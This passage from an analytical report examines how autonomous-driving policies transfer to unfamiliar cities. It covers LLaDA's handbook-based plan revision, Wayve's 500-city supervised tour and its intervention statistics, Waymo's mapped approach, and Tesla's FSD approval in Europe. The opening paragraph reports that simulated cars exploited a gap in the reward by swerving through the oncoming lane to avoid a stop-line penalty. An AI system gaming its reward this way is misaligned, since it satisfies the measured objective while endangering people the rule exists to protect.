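Some failures came from gaps in the reward. The simulator penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swerved around it through the oncoming lane. In other cases, a car pulled out to overtake while another was approaching, both braked, and neither gave way. Copies of the same policy may easily resolve such a standoff with each other, but CARLA's simulated drivers didn't. NOMAD's reward doesn't include traffic lights at all, so Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether the adapted policy obeys them.

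### Reading the local traffic code

A lane map shows where the road goes, but it doesn't contain all of a city's traffic rules. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, tried to supply the rules from the local driver's handbook. Their tool, LLaDA, needs no training. It takes a planned action in words, such as "turn right", and a description of the scene. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords from these, and LLaDA retrieves the handbook paragraphs that contain them. GPT-4 then revises the plan to fit the rules. For example, a car from San Francisco that plans to turn right at a red light in New York City gets the instruction not to turn.

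Li and colleagues tested LLaDA on driving data by fine-tuning a planner based on a language model on nuScenes recordings from Singapore and running it open-loop on recordings from Boston. With LLaDA's advice, the planner's average position error fell negligibly, from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, as did its collision rate, from 0.58% to 0.56%. The error was already much smaller than the width of a lane, so the planner can't often have been on the wrong side of the road. Most nuScenes recordings show cars driving straight ahead, where the handbook rarely changes the plan. A test limited to junctions where the two cities' rules differ would have been more informative.

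Li and colleagues also acknowledge that running a language model for every decision was too slow for closed-loop driving, and that inaccurate scene descriptions led to bad advice. LLaDA and NOMAD could in principle be combined, since the handbook covers turns at red lights and the map covers narrow lanes. Neither the handbook nor the map contains unwritten habits, such as Pittsburgh's custom of letting an oncoming car turn left first. Wang and colleagues list such local conventions among the things their method can't learn from a map.

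## One driving model on public roads in 500 cities

NOMAD's test drives lasted nine seconds, in a simulator that gave the policy exact positions. In 2025 Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to car makers, drove one model of its own on public roads in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. A person sat at the wheel ready to take over, and the model had no extra training for any city. The car had to find lanes and pedestrians in its own sensor data, and other drivers reacted to it, so the tour included difficulties that nuPlan's simulator leaves out. But in its account of the first 90 cities, Wayve didn't report how often the person had to take over.

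### Ninety cities, then 506

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first three legs of the tour, which reached 90 cities in 90 days. The routes included Montana highways in a storm, hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and back streets in Yokohama. The cars drove for more than 10,000 supervised hours, half of them in dense urban areas, without high-definition maps or region-specific rules.

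Wayve had never driven its system in about 56 (62%) of these cities. It had only sparse data from car makers and other companies' fleets for about 42 (47%) of the cities, and no data for about 13 (14%). Its own fleets had collected most of their data around London, San Francisco, Stuttgart and Tokyo.

An unofficial digest of the company's announcements, kvynlim (2026), in *Wayve*, gives totals for the whole tour.

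| | First 90 cities | Whole tour |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 90 | 506 |
| Supervised driving | over 10,000 hours | 46,347 hours |
| Average per city | 111 hours | 92 hours |
| Cities with no local training data | about 13 (14%) | 219 (43%) |

Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* also reports 219 cities without local data. If Wayve counted these cities the same way throughout, about half of the cities it added after the first 90 were new to the model. The model drove 1.45 million km in total, which works out to about 2,900 km per city and an average speed of 31 km/h.

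### How new the cities were

In Wayve's February 2026 funding announcement, which its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published, "zero-shot" means without city-specific fine-tuning before deployment. All 506 cities meet that definition. Only the 219 cities with no local training data meet the stricter one, which requires that the training data contain nothing from the place. According to kvynlim's digest, 67% of the cities had less than 100 km of training data. That group includes the 219, so about 120 cities had some local data but less than 100 km, and about 167 had 100 km or more.

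A city absent from the training data may still be fairly familiar to the model. In slides on the tour, Fabris lists Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of such cities. Minato is most likely the central Tokyo ward of that name, and Tokyo is one of the places where Wayve's own fleet records data. If so, the model would have trained on nearby wards with the same signs, taxis and kinds of junction. A good drive through Minato would show that the model had not simply memorised the streets there, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the model would drive in a city in a different region.

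According to kvynlim, the model also receives two inputs, the country and the side of the road people drive on. Like the region input in Zhu and colleagues' policy, these help only if the training data includes driving of that kind. Wayve's data comes from more than 70 countries, so few, if any, of the countries on the tour can have been new to the model, and the tour mainly tested it in new cities.

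### From Britain to the United States

Wayve had earlier tested its system in a new country, the United States, in late 2024. The company's press release, published by Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, reports that 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, brought the system close to its British performance in cities and on highways. The system had to learn to turn right on red, merge onto freeways and turn left across oncoming traffic.

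EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that when Wayve first drove the model in the US, with no training on right-hand traffic, the model performed poorly. Performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after a further 400 hours. It is unclear from the wording whether the 40-fold improvement is relative to the initial US performance, but kvynlim reads it that way.

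If a 40-fold improvement brought the system up to its British performance, its first American drives were about 40 times worse than its British ones. For example, if the measure was the distance between interventions and the system went 80 km between them in Britain, it would have gone only 2 km in the US. Changing country therefore caused a very large loss in performance before any local training, but most of that loss disappeared after training on data that two cars could collect by driving about 30 hours a week each.

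Neither the press release nor the magazine names the measure, though, so the 40-fold gain is hard to interpret. It could take a car from one intervention every 100 metres to one every 4 km, which would still require constant supervision, or from one every 50 km to one every 2,000 km, which would be very good.

The improvement is also oddly steep. Going from 100 to 500 hours multiplied performance by eight, although the data grew only fivefold. Under Zheng and colleagues' scaling law, five times the data cuts open-loop error by about 26%. The results can still be compatible, because a small cut in position error may prevent many failures that were near a threshold, such as clipping a kerb. But if Wayve also improved its network or training method during those eight weeks, some of the gain would not come from the American data. Training the same network with 0, 100 and 500 hours of that data,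 and changing nothing else, would show how much the data contributed.

Accounts of the final result differ slightly too. The press release describes the system as approaching its British level, while a caption in EV Magazine, credited to Wayve, describes it as matching that level. British performance does not show how well a system trained natively in America would drive, because American roads may be easier, with wider lanes and fewer parked cars.

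### Germany and Japan

Wayve next tested a model in Germany after training it on British and American data but no German data. It did three times as well as the first model had on arriving in the US. Wayve credits the variety of the training data, but part of the gain may be because the American recordings had already taught the model to drive on the right, as Germans do.

If all these ratios use the same measure, the model's first German drives were about 13 times worse than its British ones (40 divided by 3). They were also worse than its American drives after 100 hours of local data had improved those fivefold. Data from a second country helped, but a modest amount from the target country helped more.

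Wayve also reports that training on data from all three countries gave better results in each country than training on local data alone. EV Magazine describes training loss curves in support of a similar claim for British and American data. The loss is an open-loop measure, so the curves are only indirect evidence of better driving. Changing the car can also affect performance. Training on 100 hours of data from a new vehicle improved performance on that vehicle eightfold.

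UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the system completed its first drives in Japan on the day it arrived and had doubled its score on the company's internal metric a month later. Japan drives on the left, as Britain does, so the system didn't have to switch sides of the road, which had made the move to America so hard. EVMagz adds that Japanese data made up 1% of the training data after one month and 2% after three. These shares don't show how much Japanese data the adaptation took, since 1% would be 300 hours in a training set of 30,000 hours but 3,000 hours in one of 300,000.

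The same article lists gains of up to 275% in Japan, 210% in the US, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain. Japanese recordings can hardly explain the gain in Britain, so something else must have improved, such as the network or the rest of the data. A gain of 275% multiplies the score by 3.75 and a gain of 150% multiplies it by 2.5, so Japan's multiplier is only 1.5 times Britain's. That ratio is a better estimate of what local data contributed than the 275% figure, though Japan may also have had more room to improve.

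### What 111 hours in a city can show

Suppose that the 10,000 hours in the first 90 cities were spread evenly, giving 111 hours each, and that nothing serious happened in one of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If serious events occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%. That requires λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is

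λ ≤ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With T = 111 hours, the limit is 0.027 events per hour, or one every 37 hours. A car that averaged one serious event every 37 hours would be extremely dangerous, but it would have a one-in-twenty chance of driving 111 hours without one. If the true rate were one event per 100 hours in all 90 cities, about 30 of them would still have no recorded events.

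The limit gets tighter as the hours add up.

| Event-free driving | Hours | Highest rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first 90 cities | 111 | one per 37 hours |
| The 13 cities with no data in the first 90 | about 1,400 | one per 470 hours |
| All 219 cities with no data | about 20,000 | one per 6,700 hours |
| The whole tour | 46,347 | one per 15,400 hours |

These figures assume that no serious event happened and, for the groups of cities, that the hours were split evenly among the cities. The larger limits apply to the average over all the cities in a group, so they don't rule out a few dangerous cities among many safe ones. The hours were probably split unevenly. If half of the first 10,000 hours went to nine large cities, the other 81 would have had about 62 hours each.

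To show that serious events happen less than once in 10,000 hours in one city, a company would need 30,000 event-free hours there. Doing this in each of the 506 cities would take 15 million hours, more than 300 times as much driving as the tour. A tour can therefore provide good evidence about the average over many cities, but very little about any one of them.

Supervision makes a crash-free record even less informative, because the safety driver brakes when the car is about to hit something. The record reflects both the driving policy and the safety driver, so a careful enough driver could produce a crash-free one with a poor policy.

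### Results that would allow a judgement

The number of interventions would be more useful than the number of crashes. Interventions are more frequent, so far fewer hours of driving are needed to learn something from them, and they record the moments when the policy failed or looked likely to. If a driver intervened ten times in 111 hours, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about one every 6 hours to one every 23. That is precise enough to tell a poor system from a good one but not to rank cities, because if two cities had the same true rate, a split at least as uneven as ten interventions to five would still happen by chance about 30% of the time.

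Wayve must have some of this information already. According to kvynlim, Wayve's simulator, Ghost Gym, rebuilds real drives so that engineers can replay interventions and check that later models don't repeat the mistake. Some safety drivers take over much earlier than others, and the same replays could correct for this by estimating what the car would have done if the driver had waited.

The most informative measure of transfer would compare cities with and without training data. The tour was large enough for this comparison, with about 20,000 hours in the 219 cities that had no training data. If interventions per 1,000 km were about as frequent in those cities as in the other 287, the model would have transferred well on average. Separate figures for cities with under 100 km of data and cities with more would show how much a little local driving helps. The groups would need a similar mix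 of roads, because intervention rates on an Italian farm track and a Tokyo expressway can differ for reasons unrelated to training data.

Choosing the routes in advance matters because a crew that can pick its roads may unintentionally avoid the difficult ones. NoCrash used 25 fixed pairs of start and end points, and a tour could also fix its routes by drawing destinations at random in each city before the car arrives. To complete the test with a native reference, Wayve could train a second version of the model with plenty of data from, say, ten of the new cities and drive both versions over the same routes.

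### Waymo: few cities, no driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has expanded in nearly the opposite way, using laser scanners and radar as well as cameras and mapping its routes in detail before it serves a city. kvynlim describes extensive mapping and engineering for each new place, although Waymo has recently moved towards large networks trained end to end. A policy that relies on a stored map gets the local lanes and traffic lights in advance, so Waymo's arrival in a city isn't a zero-shot test like Wayve's.

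Waymo has driven in far fewer cities than Wayve but has far more evidence for each. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Waymo was operating commercially in five American cities and had driven more than 100 million miles with no one at the wheel, about 110 times the distance of Wayve's whole tour. No one in the car could have prevented the policy's mistakes on those miles. The real split between cities was surely uneven, but an even one would give each city 20 million miles. If a kind of event never happened in one of those cities, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate there at one per 6.7 million miles, compared with one per 600 miles for an average city on Wayve's tour.

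Waymo's record is evidence that a system can drive safely in a place its engineers have prepared. Wayve's tour is evidence that a system can function without that preparation. Waymo plans to enter London, where it will have to switch from right-hand to left-hand traffic, the reverse of the switch Wayve made in moving to the US.

Wayve can now collect similar evidence in its home country. In September 2026 it began carrying Uber passengers in London in what Wayve (2026) calls the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. The cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es, and a licensed driver stays behind the wheel. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that London's transport authority approved up to 15 of them for a one-year trial. Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*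 (Popa, 2026) explains that Wayve's cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

If all 15 cars drove ten hours a day for a year, they would log about 55,000 hours, more than the 500-city tour. If no serious event occurred in that year, the upper limit on the rate of such events in London would be one per 18,000 hours, again for the car and its driver together. This would not be evidence of transfer, because Wayve has recorded its own driving in London since at least 2019.

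### Tesla in Europe

Tesla sells its supervised system, until recently called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to ordinary customers, who must watch the road and take over when necessary. In Europe, regulators must decide whether the evidence is good enough to approve the system. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first to approve it. By October 2026, seven other countries, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, had granted national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026).

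A committee of the EU's 27 member states can extend the approval to the whole Union. Prior (2026) counted 12 states supporting Tesla in late November, three fewer than it needs, after the committee's meeting had been postponed again. The vote may now take place on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC had objected that a single national approval could open city streets and rural roads across Europe to hands-off driving.

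ETSC's objection raises the question of whether test results from Dutch roads transfer to other member states. Dutch roads have an unusual number of cyclists and separate cycle paths, while some other member states have mountain passes or left-hand traffic, as in Ireland and Malta. Tests on Dutch roads alone would be weak evidence about driving in those countries, for the same reason that a good score in Boston was weak evidence about Singapore.

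The known conditions of the approval concern rules more than performance. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November RDW approved a set of changes Tesla had requested. One change cuts the margin by which the software may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. A policy cloned from drivers who speed will learn to speed, and a fixed cap corrects this in every country without retraining.

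The evidence on safety is harder to examine. A Reuters investigation found it thinner than Tesla claims, and The News International reports that researchers question the figures on crash reduction. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Counts of interventions would also be less reliable from customers than from trained safety drivers, since they depend on people paying attention. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked the federal road-safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The same article notes that Tesla asked the European authorities to keep its safety file sealed, so outsiders can't check which roads the tests covered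 or how the system did on each.
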